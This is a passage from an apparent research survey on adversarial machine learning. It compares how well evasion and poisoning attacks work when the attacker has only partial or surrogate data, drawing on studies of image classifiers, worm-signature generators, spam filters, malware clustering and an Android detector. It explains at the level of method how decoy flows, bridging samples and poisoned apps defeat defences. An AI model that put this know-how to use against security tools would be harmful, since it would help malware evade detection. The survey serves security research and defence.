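McFadden and colleagues also tested an attacker who picked changes at random and had up to 20 attempts per app. With matched models, this attacker succeeded 63 per cent of the time, about as often as one who prepared each app on the surrogate and sent it once. Across all combinations, the random attacker succeeded 59 per cent of the time and the one using the surrogate 43 per cent. A surrogate dataset is therefore most useful to an attacker who has only one attempt or wants to avoid alerting the defender with repeated failures.

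## Experiments that vary the match between the attacker's and the target's data

In the malware experiments, the surrogate and the target often differed in several ways at once. For example, the PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov gathered themselves came from different sources and included none of the original samples, so we can't tell how much each difference weakened the attack. With images, researchers can change one thing at a time. They can draw two training sets from a large collection of labelled photographs so that the sets share exactly a quarter of their samples, then repeat the experiment with half. They can also check by eye that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat, whereas malware labels usually come from antivirus programs that disagree with one another.

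### Sharing samples and classes

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, object that most research on transfer gives the attacker the target's entire training set. (One exception was the 2018 FAIL study, in which evasion was less successful when the attacker had only part of the data.) They consider an attacker who can't query the target, doesn't know its training data or all the classes it recognises, and has only one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender. Their example is a hospital model that judges pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the model but couldn't test it first and would have to guess which categories of pain it uses.

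Richards and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and three other image sets. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs in 100 classes, Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in 10 classes, and Mini-ImageNet has larger photographs in 100 classes. The surrogate and the target each got half of the training images and half of the classes. The researchers varied the number of classes the two models shared, and the share of images from those classes that both models trained on (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). The size of the training sets stayed the same, so it could not affect the comparison.

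Both models had the same network design. The attack took 1,000 small steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Richards and colleagues measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy on test images from the common classes, and averaged five runs, each with a new random choice of classes and images.

| Image set | Correlation of success with share of images in common | Correlation of success with number of classes in common |
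|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Some numbers in the table are negative because a closer match did not always help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the models had no images in common than when they had all of them in common. On CIFAR-100, attacks did better when the models had fewer classes in common. Richards and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this.

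Some of the odd results may be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 experiment covered 25 combinations of shared images and shared classes. With that many, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation above about 0.4 or below about −0.4 roughly one time in twenty. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 are far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the −0.43 on CIFAR-10, especially since the CIFAR-10 models had only five classes each, which allowed fewer combinations.

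The percentage of shared images applies only to the classes that the two models have in common. If two models have 50 classes each and share two of them, an overlap of "100 per cent" means that they share every image in those two classes, which is only about 4 per cent of their training data. Two models with identical training sets would also have an overlap of 100 per cent.

Results varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, probably because each run picked the shared classes at random and measured success only on them. If the two shared classes are breeds of dog, a small change to an image may turn one into the other, while a dog and a lorry are harder to confuse. With 50 shared classes, such differences average out. This variation matters as much as the average to an attacker with a single chance, who has to plan for an unlucky draw.

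### Attacking without relying on particular classes

An attack on an image classifier tends to push the image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach on the surrogate. If the target doesn't have that class, the push may be wasted. Richards and colleagues therefore designed a masked attack. At each of 250 steps, it calculates how to change the image 100 times, each time hiding a different random selection of the surrogate's classes, and averages the changes so that the result can't depend heavily on any one class. This is similar to averaging over many possible targets, except that the attacker is uncertain about the target's list of classes.

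With the masked attack, the number of common classes had almost no effect on CIFAR-100 or Mini-ImageNet, but success rose steadily with the share of common images. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, showed the same general trend, but Richards and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each combination. They suggest that an attacker could simulate a target with few common classes and no common images, and use the masked attack's success rate on the simulated target as a lower bound on its success against the real one.

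That bound holds only if the simulation includes every way the target's data and model differ from the attacker's. The attacker would have to build the simulated target with data from their own source, so the simulation would account for sampling error and missing classes but not for source mismatch. The check of splitting a surrogate dataset in half also misses source mismatch. The real target might also have a different network design, which Richards and colleagues did not test.

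Richards and colleagues tested adversarial training by applying it to both the surrogate and the target. On Mini-ImageNet, this lowered the target's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points, with the largest drop when the models had few classes in common. They think the target had become too specialised in resisting the alterations that its own data and classes produce. But Zhang and colleagues found that training a surrogate on slightly altered images makes its attacks transfer better, so some of the drop may have come from improving the surrogate.

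These experiments allowed very large changes to the images. The limit of 0.3 is about 77 out of 255, nearly ten times the limit of 8 that Zhang and colleagues used. Five runs are few when results vary this much, although more would have taken a lot of computing. Richards and colleagues estimated that a full study on ImageNet would take 40,000 hours on a graphics processor. They mention malware as a motivation but did not test it. Because they always split a single image set, even models that shared no training images had data from the same source.

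### Photographs from two search engines

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected data from two sources for *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. DUMB stands, loosely, for dataset sources, model architecture (the network design) and balance (the proportions of the classes). The surrogate and the target can match or differ in each, which gives eight combinations. A real attacker usually doesn't know which combination applies.

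Alecci and colleagues set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they downloaded one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and bad images automatically and by hand, and kept 10,000 images per set. They trained three network designs (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) on each set, with the first class making up 50, 40, 30 or 20 per cent of the training images, which gave 24 models per task. They then created seven kinds of attack on each model and tested them on all 24.

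Network design affected the attacks' success most. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the target had the same design, and often almost failed when they didn't. In the men-and-women task, the best attack fooled the target nearly every time in four of the eight combinations. Attacks generally did best in the four combinations where the designs matched, including two where the photographs came from different search engines.

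Part of the apparent benefit of knowing the target's design may have come from shared pretraining. Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned their models, which normally means starting from weights already trained on a large image collection. If they did so, two ResNet models began with identical weights, while a ResNet and a VGG model did not.

The effect of the data source is less clear. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with the reverse. For cats and dogs, the two distributions of success rates almost overlapped, even though a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.01. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained targets did better, but those targets were also less accurate to begin with. Alecci and colleagues conclude that creating surrogate data can make attacks less successful. However, the surrogate and the target had different sources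 in both directions, so the test shows only that one direction can be easier than the other and doesn't measure how the mismatch itself affects success.

The mismatch was probably mild, because Bing and Google search much the same web and the researchers checked both sets of photographs by the same rules. They removed duplicates within each set but did not report looking for photographs that appeared in both.

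The attacker gained little from a surrogate that matched the target poorly. Alecci and colleagues also tried six simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square. These outperformed attacks designed on a surrogate in 24 per cent of comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes and 30 per cent for men and women. Most of these cases occurred when the surrogate and the target had different network designs. Random changes also did well in McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments, though with up to 20 attempts per app.

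### Unequal classes

Alecci and colleagues found that class proportions strongly affected which images they could get the target to misclassify. When men made up only 20 per cent of the target's training images, it was easy to make the target classify a man as a woman, whatever the proportions in the surrogate's data, but extremely hard to make it classify a woman as a man. A model trained on four times as many women as men can do well in training by classifying ambiguous images as women, so photographs of men tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. Attacks on the rarer class also needed smaller changes to the image.

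Malware datasets rarely contain equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. About 4 per cent of the apps in the Drebin collection are malicious, so a detector trained on it should, other things being equal, tend to classify malware as harmless. A company can remove much of this bias by adjusting the detector's threshold after training, as Biggio and colleagues did in the PDF experiments. Having the wrong proportions of malicious and harmless files in a surrogate dataset may therefore hinder an attacker less than not knowing the company's threshold.

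### Targets with adversarial training

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) repeated the attacks on targets trained in nine further ways, most of them forms of adversarial training. In 20.5 per cent of tests the extra training backfired, meaning the attack succeeded more often than it did against an ordinary model. They report that these failures were concentrated in the two combinations where both the network design and the class balance differed. Those combinations accounted for 61 per cent of the failures, but they also contain half of all possible pairs of surrogate and target, so their share of the failures was only moderately higher than their share of the pairs.

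| What differed between surrogate and target | Share of all pairs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | 50% | 48% |
| Network design | 67% | 81% |
| Class balance | 75% | 76% |

A difference in design made the training about twice as likely to backfire, while a difference in source or balance had almost no effect. Nearly three quarters of the failures involved attacks that had worked less than 20 per cent of the time against the ordinary model, where even a small increase in the success rate counts as a failure. The table therefore fits the earlier finding that a different design weakens attacks more than a different search engine does.

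The source of the photographs did matter in the hardest task, telling men from women, where adversarial training gave much less protection if the attacker's photographs came from the other search engine. Adversarial training may work even less well when the datasets differ more. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests detectors of manipulated faces under four of the eight combinations, and reports that some kinds of adversarial training made the detectors less robust when the attacker and the defender used different datasets.

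### One pattern for every image

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), however, found in *X-Transfer Attacks* that the choice of surrogate data hardly matters. They attacked CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions by training on huge collections of captioned pictures. They looked for a single faint pattern that would mislead a model when added to any picture, while changing each pixel by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255.

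They use "surrogate dataset" to mean the pictures on which they tested and adjusted the pattern. They used 16 CLIP models as surrogates and tried the finished pattern on nine others, in eight classification tasks. With ImageNet as the surrogate dataset, the targets lost an average of 69.2 per cent of their original accuracy. With MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they lost 65.4 per cent. The largest difference was on STL-10, a set of small photographs, where the loss was 47 per cent with ImageNet and 37 per cent with MSCOCO.

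The number of surrogate models made a much larger difference. A pattern designed on a single model removed 48 per cent of the targets' accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a pool of 16 models and 76 per cent for a pool of 64. Huang and colleagues conclude that how well an attack transfers depends mainly on the surrogate models and not on the surrogate dataset.

But we can learn little from their result about the data used to train a surrogate. Other groups had already trained the 16 models on collections of up to billions of web pictures, and some of the targets were trained on the same public collections. So the attacker started with models that had much in common with the targets, and needed more pictures only to adjust the pattern.

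Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the surrogates' training data influenced the attack, even though the choice of pictures used to adjust the attack made little difference. Most of the patterns looked vaguely like buildings, but the pattern made with surrogate models fine-tuned on aerial photographs looked like an aerial photograph.

### Attacks with very few or unrelated images

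Earlier researchers had asked whether an attack could succeed with almost no data. In the "no-box" setting, the attacker has neither the target's training data nor its answers to queries, only a few samples of the kind the target classifies. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a surrogate on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and attacked seven models trained on the full 1.2 million. The targets averaged 67 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs.

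An ordinary attack on the whole network reduced the targets' accuracy only to 50 per cent when it was designed on this surrogate. The same attack reduced it to 14 per cent when it was designed on a surrogate trained with all 1.2 million photographs.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues got around this by attacking only the surrogate's first layer. The early layers of an image network detect simple features such as edges and colours, which a model can learn from a few pictures of almost anything. The attacker alters a photograph until it produces a response in that first layer similar to the response to a photograph from a different class. Because the target's early layer differs slightly from the surrogate's, the attacker also searches for the small disturbance that would most reduce this similarity, and alters the photograph so that the attack should still work despite it.

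| Photographs used to train the surrogate | Targets' average accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 14% |

The attack did as well with 10,000 photographs as the ordinary one did with 1.2 million. It could change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 26 out of 255, which is a third of the limit Richards and colleagues set and twice the limit Huang and colleagues set. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained on STL-10 instead of ImageNet, and the targets' accuracy fell to 16 per cent. This is weaker evidence about mismatched data than it seems, because the pictures in STL-10 came from ImageNet and the surrogate was a larger network.

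*Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested an attacker whose photographs did not match the target's data. In one experiment, the target classified CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, and the attacker had 4,000 photographs of places. When the researchers relabelled these with the target's answers and trained a surrogate on them, its attacks worked 22 per cent of the time. They then used the photographs to guide a program that generated new images meant to be close to the boundary between two classes. A surrogate trained on the target's answers to these images produced attacks that worked 78 per cent of the time.

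Varying the number of photographs from 1,000 to 5,000 made little difference to the second method's results. The attacker had mostly replaced data with queries, since the target had to label the generated images. An attacker who relies on honeypots to avoid contact with the target couldn't make those queries.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used surrogate data for different purposes. Richards and colleagues varied the data used to train the whole surrogate, while Huang and colleagues took surrogates that other groups had trained and varied only the pictures used afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained their own surrogate but used only the part of it that needs the least data. An attacker's own data matters less when the attack relies on features that the target would have learned from almost any data, or on a model that already has those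 features.

The size of the changes doesn't explain the pattern well. Larger changes should make an attack less sensitive to errors in the surrogate, so data should have mattered least in the experiments by Richards and colleagues, who allowed the largest changes. Yet shared images had a strong effect in two of their four image sets. Size also can't explain why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave such different results, because the limit was the same for both.

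The number of images per class is a better candidate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. With many examples, two models can learn nearly the same rule from entirely different images, so sharing images adds little. In the simple example in the theory section, two models trained on 500 samples each, with no samples in common, have an alignment of 0.83. With 5,000 samples each, the alignment is 0.98. Sharing all the samples would raise both figures to 1, a gain of 0.17 with 500 samples and 0.02 with 5,000.

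However, the experiments by Richards and colleagues don't isolate this cause. They trained the models for CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet for 200 passes through the data, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to fit the quirks of individual images, which would also make shared images more valuable. They also used different networks. A direct test would be to train models on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of images per class and keep everything else fixed.

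### From photographs to malware

Two models can share weaknesses without sharing any training samples, provided that both have enough examples. This is the most useful result for an attacker with a honeypot, which rarely catches the same files that the target was trained on. But a malware detector with two labels may in effect have to learn hundreds of families, so what counts as enough probably depends on the number of samples per family. An attacker with 10,000 files may have thousands from one common worm and three from a rare Trojan, in which case the surrogate should be a better guide to disguising the worm.

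The experiments on shared classes apply most directly to systems that classify malicious files by family. Richards and colleagues point out that antivirus products recognise very different sets of families and keep changing them. If a detector outputs only "malicious" or "legitimate", the attacker knows both labels but may disagree with the target about which files belong under each. For example, a company might count programs that display unwanted advertisements as malicious, while the attacker labels them legitimate.

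The attacks that needed little data are harder to apply to malware detectors. The early layers of an image model detect features such as edges and colours, which mean much the same in any photograph, but a model that takes keyword counts as input has no comparable layer. The malware studies in the previous section also mostly used detectors trained on their own data, without a common pretrained model. If security companies began to build detectors by fine-tuning the same public model, an attacker could start from it too and might need far fewer malware samples.

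Image attacks also tolerate more error in the surrogate, because the attacker can change every pixel a little in either direction. A malware author has fewer changes to choose from, so an error in the surrogate is more likely to leave the attacker with no change that works.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns the source of the data. Photographs of cats from Bing and Google probably differ much less than worms from a honeypot and Trojans from websites. Šrndić and Laskov's surrogate did badly on the original PDF files, even though its own files came from plausible sources. An attacker therefore can't use the small effect of switching search engines to estimate how much less effective an attack would be if it used honeypot data against a detector trained on customers' files.

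## Experiments on poisoning with partial knowledge of the data

A poisoning attacker can run honeypots to sample the kind of data that a company collects, and can add to that data by sending files to the company's own honeypots. Some poisoning attacks need almost no information about the rest of the company's data, while others depend on individual files.

### Misleading a worm-signature generator

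Some of the earliest experiments concerned worm signatures, patterns that a firewall can look for in network traffic. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, generated signatures automatically from two pools of flows (a flow is the data sent over one connection). The suspicious pool might hold everything that reached a network of honeypots, and the innocuous pool held ordinary traffic. Polygraph looked for strings of bytes that were common in the suspicious pool and rare in the innocuous one. This can work even if a worm rewrites most of its contents with each copy, because a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the exploit to work.

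Polygraph's developers had reported that it still worked when at least 80 per cent of the suspicious pool was unrelated to the worm. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that less noise could defeat it if the attacker designed the noise. Whenever their simulated worm attacked a machine, it also sent one or two decoys, which resembled the worm but lacked the bytes the exploit needs. A honeypot would store the worm and its decoys together, since it treats everything it receives as suspicious.

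Polygraph produced three types of signature. Two of them listed strings that a flow must contain, one in any order and the other in a fixed order. To mislead these two types, the attacker gave each decoy some random strings that also appeared in the copy of the worm it accompanied. Polygraph grouped similar flows before it wrote a signature, and it tended to group each copy of the worm with its own decoy instead of with other copies. The resulting signature matched only that copy. The attacker needed almost no information about the defender's data.

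The third type, the Bayes signature, gave each string a score based on how much more often it occurred in suspicious flows than in innocuous ones, and flagged any flow whose total exceeded a threshold. To mislead it, the attacker needed a string that occurs in 5 to 20 per cent of ordinary web requests, such as the name and version of a browser. The decoys contained overlapping pieces of this string, and Polygraph gave each piece a positive score. An ordinary request with the whole string then received the scores for all the pieces and could score higher than the worm.

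Perdisci and colleagues found about 300 suitable strings in a surrogate dataset of 5,000 web flows. They had recorded the traffic on a university network in late 2004 and split it into separate datasets for the attacker, Polygraph's innocuous pool and testing, so the surrogate came from the same source as the defender's data. Sampling error was also small, since 5,000 flows are enough to estimate a frequency of 10 per cent to within about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers expected the strings to be common on other networks because the flows involved many clients and web servers, but they didn't test this.

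In one test with ten copies of the worm and one decoy per copy, the strictest Bayes threshold that still detected the worm also flagged 11.7 per cent of innocuous flows. The researchers then repeated the attack 45 times with one pair of strings and 20 times with another. The table gives the share of runs in which Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature. The researchers counted a Bayes signature as useless if it flagged more than 1 per cent of innocuous flows.

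| Type of signature | First pair, one decoy | First pair, two decoys | Second pair, one decoy | Second pair, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings in any order | 73% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| Strings in a fixed order | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44% | 62% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50 per cent noise, or one decoy per worm, can prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures most of the time. That is true of most of the signature types individually, but a defender may need only one good signature. With one decoy per worm, all three types failed together in fewer than half of the runs.

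The paper discusses defences without testing them. A defender could ignore flows that contain common strings, but the attacker has too many to choose from. Counting each byte of a flow only once would weaken the attack on Bayes signatures without necessarily stopping it. A more thorough defence is to let each suspicious flow reach a monitored program and keep the flow only if it takes control of the program, which a decoy can't do. Perdisci and colleagues object that such monitoring doesn't work for worms that attack the operating system itself.

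### Poisoning with genuine worms

In *Paragraph*, Polygraph's developers, Newsome, Karp and Song, show that checking every sample would not be enough, because a worm can mislead the system through its own contents even when the suspicious pool contains only genuine copies of the worm.

Suppose every copy of a worm carries 400 irrelevant strings. A signature that requires everything the captured copies have in common will require all 400. If the worm then leaves out one string, the signature stops working until the defender captures a new copy and updates the signature, and the worm can repeat this with a different string each time, for a total of 400 times.

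A simpler version doesn't require the worm to find out when the defender has updated the signature. Each copy includes each irrelevant string with probability p. If there are α strings, about αp^s of them will happen to be in all of the first s copies that the defender captures, and will end up in the signature. The next copy contains all of these with probability p^(αp^s), so the signature misses a share

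1 − p^(αp^s)

of new copies. With 400 strings and p = 0.995, a signature based on 200 captured copies would still miss 52 per cent.

Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the defender monitored 1,000 addresses. A worm that used neither trick infected about 0.5 per cent of the computers before the defender had the five copies needed for an accurate signature. Leaving out strings one at a time raised this to 33 per cent, and including them at random raised it to 30.5 per cent. The simulation favoured the defender by assuming that every new signature reached all the computers instantly. However, a defender with more honeypots would do better. The worm sent about 4.3 million probes for each one that reached a monitored address, so monitoring ten times as many addresses would have yielded copies ten times as fast.

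An attacker can do all this without surrogate data. The same tricks fail against a Bayes signature if the defender sets its threshold using only the innocuous pool, because the irrelevant strings don't occur there. To get around this defence, the attacker has to use strings that do occur in innocuous traffic, and so needs to know something about that traffic.

Newsome and colleagues work out how much. The attacker picks α strings that tend to occur together in one kind of ordinary request, and puts a random share β of them in each copy of the worm. Let q be the share of innocuous flows that contain any given one of these strings, and w the estimated probability that an innocuous flow contains the worm's essential bytes. An ordinary request with all α strings will score at least as high as the worm if

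q < β and (q/β)^(α(1−β)) ≤ w.

The defender must then either block those requests or let the worm through. With ten strings, β = 0.3 and w = 1 in 10,000, the attack works if q is below about 8 per cent. But if q is too low, the defender could block the affected requests without much harm. An attacker who aimed for 5 per cent could estimate q to within about one percentage point from only 500 requests, if they came from the right source. With 100 strings, q could be as high as 26 per cent, but it would be hard to find so many that occur together. Newsome and colleagues think an attacker who knows the protocol well could probably choose suitable strings without seeing the innocuous pool.

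### Word lists as a substitute for email

Spam filters that learn from the words in labelled emails have similar weaknesses. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), a separate study from Suciu's work on Windows detectors, describes two attacks from earlier research. In one, a spammer fills emails with words from a dictionary. Once users mark these emails as spam, the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail. In the other, the spam imitates a specific message that the attacker wants the filter to block, such as a competitor's offer to a customer.

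A dictionary is a crude surrogate for the contents of someone's inbox. It doesn't show how often the person's correspondents use each word, but the attacker only needs a list that covers most of their vocabulary, and extra words only make the attack emails longer. The attack on a single message needs fewer words but a better guess about what it will contain.

One defence against such attacks is RONI ("reject on negative impact"). It compares a filter trained with a suspicious email to one trained without it, and discards the email if it lowers accuracy by more than a set amount. This test should catch an email stuffed with dictionary words. But emails that imitate a single message may have little effect on overall accuracy, and Suciu and colleagues say that RONI fails to stop them.

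### Building bridges between clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, until the remaining clusters are farther apart than some cutoff. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members, so a few well-placed samples can join two large clusters, which researchers call bridging. For example, if the closest members of two clusters are 1 unit apart and the cutoff is 0.6, the clusters stay separate. A new sample halfway between those two members is 0.5 units from each, so the clusters merge. Bridging a gap of 2 units would take three samples.

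In their 2013 clustering paper, Biggio and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on malware samples described by six features of their web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the web addresses. Clustering 475 samples at a time gave about nine clusters. Adding 25 attack samples, or 5 per cent of the total, raised the number of clusters to between 20 and 25.

The number of clusters rose because the researchers let the algorithm choose a new cutoff after each addition. A lower cutoff can separate clusters that a bridge has joined, but it also breaks up others. They always picked the cutoff that came closest to restoring the original clusters. A real defender wouldn't know the original clusters and would probably choose worse, so the experiment may understate the damage. On images of three handwritten digits, about two attack samples among 990 genuine ones were enough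 to produce 100 clusters, the most the experiment allowed.

In a 2014 study, Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source clustering tool, which they set to record the kinds of action each program performed while running. The attacker could make malware perform extra actions but not remove any, so each attack sample still did what the original malware did. They used half of a collection of 3,131 samples from before September 2009 for the attack. Adding 2 per cent attack samples reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5 per cent merged everything into a single cluster.

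The attack was weaker on 657 samples from five families that were common in 2013. It disrupted the clusters but couldn't merge them all, because eventually every available bridge was too far from the clusters it was supposed to connect. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the newer samples had too few features for the attacker to work with, but they had 78, compared with 85 in the older collection. That difference is small, so these families may have been harder to connect for some other reason.

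### Clustering attacks without the defender's samples

Like the 2013 paper, the Malheur study assumed perfect knowledge and didn't test a surrogate dataset. The attacker knew every sample the defender was clustering and built the attack samples from those files. The researchers had split each collection in half and used one half only to set the cutoff, so they could have designed the attack on that half and tested it on the other.

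The results still give a rough range for what an attacker with a surrogate dataset could achieve. Randomly generated attack samples had no effect on the malware clusters because each one formed a new cluster. An attacker with a surrogate should do better than this, but worse than an attacker with perfect knowledge of the data.

Sampling error may matter more here than it does for evasion. The best place for a bridge depends on the two closest members of the clusters, and two datasets from one source can show similar typical behaviour for each family but have different samples at the edges. In the example above, the bridge fails if either edge is more than 0.1 units farther away than the attacker thought. The attacker could make up for this with a chain of closely spaced samples that starts well inside one cluster and ends well inside the other. Biggio and colleagues similarly point out that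 an attacker who doesn't know the cutoff can assume a low value and use more samples.

An attacker who wants to hide samples in an existing cluster has the same problem. In the 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues hid images of the digit 3 among images of 6 by making each 3 more like the nearest 6. Moderate changes merged the two groups, but larger ones separated some of the 3s again, because the most altered images no longer connected to the others. An attacker who could only test on a surrogate might easily alter the samples too much.

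Neither paper tests a defence. Biggio and colleagues think clustering methods based on averages might resist bridging better, since a few samples between two large clusters hardly move their averages. The 2014 paper suggests limiting the features an attacker can manipulate.

### Poisoning an Android malware detector

Experiments on classifiers have tested surrogate data more directly. As the theory section described, Demontis and colleagues used separate data from the same source to poison digit and face classifiers and raise their overall error rate. Suciu and colleagues tested a malware detector, with an attacker who wanted to cause a single mistake. FAIL stands for the four things they varied: the features the attacker knows, the algorithm, the instances (training samples), and the attacker's leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change.

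The attack targets a version of the Drebin detector. The attacker has a malicious app that the detector recognises and wants the detector to accept it after retraining. The attacker adds some of the app's features to similar but harmless apps and gets the altered apps into the training set. The detector may then learn to treat those features as signs of a harmless app. The attacker can add at most 425 apps, or 0.5 per cent of the training set, and has no control over how the defender labels them.

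Suciu and colleagues tested poisoning with partial knowledge of the data, using 1,717 malicious apps. The attacker first tries each attack on a surrogate, and the perceived success is the share that work there. The attacker then launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate, and the actual success is the share of all 1,717 that work on the target. The last column of the table shows how many would have worked if the attacker had launched every attack.

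| Attacker's knowledge | Perceived success | Actual success | Success if all launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including all 85,148 training apps | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 of the training apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| 43,865 other apps from the same distribution | 36% | 29% | 39% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same distribution | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| A different learning algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
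| 60 per cent of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| 20 per cent of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

An attacker with a small surrogate dataset of 8,514 independent apps succeeded less than half as often as one with perfect knowledge. Only about 40 per cent of the attacks that succeeded on the small surrogate also succeeded on the target (21 out of 53), compared with about 80 per cent for the larger surrogate (29 out of 36). However, the larger surrogate led the attacker to wrongly expect an attack to fail in about 10 per cent of cases.

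Suciu and colleagues argue that the attack depends on particular apps being in the target's training set. If the set includes the harmless app the attacker started from, it already contains evidence that apps of this kind are harmless, and the altered versions add to it. If the original is missing, the altered versions are the only such evidence, and the target's other training apps may cancel out their effect.

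The table suggests that whether the attacker's apps are in the target's training set matters less than how many apps the attacker has. Reducing the attacker's data to 8,514 apps, all from the target's training set, lowered the actual success rate from 50 to 27 per cent. Replacing those apps with independent ones lowered it only another 6 points, to 21 per cent. This helps an attacker whose honeypots rarely catch the same files as the company's. However, the independent apps came from the same distribution as the target's, so the experiment measured sampling error and didn't test what happens when the attacker's data comes from a different source.

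### Labels from antivirus programs

The attack fails if the defender labels the altered apps as malicious. To test whether this would happen, Suciu and colleagues built 19,632 altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, whose antivirus programs had supplied the labels in the Drebin collection. For 7,785 of these, VirusTotal now gave malicious labels where the Drebin collection had harmless ones, probably because antivirus companies had learned to recognise the apps since the collection was made. VirusTotal labelled 89 per cent of the other 11,847 as harmless.

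The 89 per cent figure therefore applies to an attacker who starts with apps that antivirus programs still consider harmless. If the 7,785 apps all count as failures, only 54 per cent of the altered apps would have received the label the attacker wanted. An attacker who relies on an old public dataset can thus lose much of the poison to outdated labels, even if the apps closely match the defender's. Checking the labels on VirusTotal first would avoid this, but it would also show the altered apps to security companies before the attack.

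### The same study on images

Suciu and colleagues also poisoned a neural network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, running 100 attacks at each level of knowledge. Partial knowledge of the data made little difference here. The actual success rate was 70 per cent for an attacker who knew the whole training set, 68 per cent for one who knew 70 per cent of it, and 69 or 62 per cent for attackers who also had some independent images.

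The 62 per cent was for the attacker with the most independent images. Suciu and colleagues think this attacker more often started from photographs the target had never seen. But with only 100 attacks, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

In an evasion experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker's knowledge seemed to matter far more. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for one with 70 per cent of the target's training images. Attackers with 80 per cent of those images, plus new images from the same distribution, succeeded 18 or 19 per cent of the time. All three expected to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time.

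Suciu and colleagues conclude that success declines sharply as the attacker has fewer of the target's training images. But all the attackers they tested had most of the training set, and having 80 per cent of it was no better than having 70. The decline is more likely due to the attacker with full knowledge having the target network itself, while the others had to train their own. Katzir and Elovici found that attacks on digits seldom transferred even between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. To separate the two causes, Suciu and colleagues would have had to test an attacker who trained a new network on the full training set.

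### Hiding features and limiting changes

Keeping features secret protected the Android detector much better than keeping the data secret. When the attacker didn't know 40 per cent of the features, the attack's success rate fell to 12 per cent, though the attacker still expected 77 per cent. This is a larger effect than McFadden and colleagues found for evasion, but their feature sets overlapped heavily and their attacker didn't have to predict the effect of retraining.

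Suciu and colleagues consider secret features the most promising defence for linear detectors such as Drebin. In their neural network experiments, hiding the outer part of each image reduced the success rate of evasion from 80 per cent to 7 per cent or less. It made little difference to poisoning, possibly because the outer part of a photograph contains less information about the object in it. Depending on secret features alone would be risky, given these mixed results and because a company would have to keep the features secret for years from former employees and from anyone who takes its product apart.

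A company can also use features that outsiders can't change, which helps even if the attacker knows what they are. When an attacker with perfect knowledge of the data could alter only the features in an Android app's manifest (a file that lists its permissions and components), the attack's success rate fell from 50 to 32 per cent.

The effect was stronger in a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. Suciu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could write misleading posts but not edit the databases, and the attack succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. This defence may be hard to apply to malware detection, because the attacker writes the program and so controls most of what a detector can measure.

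### Filtering the training data

Suciu and colleagues tested three ways of removing poison before training. The first was RONI, and the second was a version of RONI that starts from a known mistake, such as a malicious app that got through, and looks for the training samples that caused it. The third, micromodels, trains a separate small model on each period of the data and rejects samples that most of the models flag as suspicious. This relies on a short attack affecting only a few periods.

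None of the three defences worked well for the Android detector. RONI often took too long to run, and it found no poison in the 97 successful attacks for which it finished. The version of RONI that starts from a known mistake corrected 15 per cent of the attacks, and micromodels rejected the entire training set. The attack used 77 altered apps on average, so it could succeed even if each app had only a small effect.

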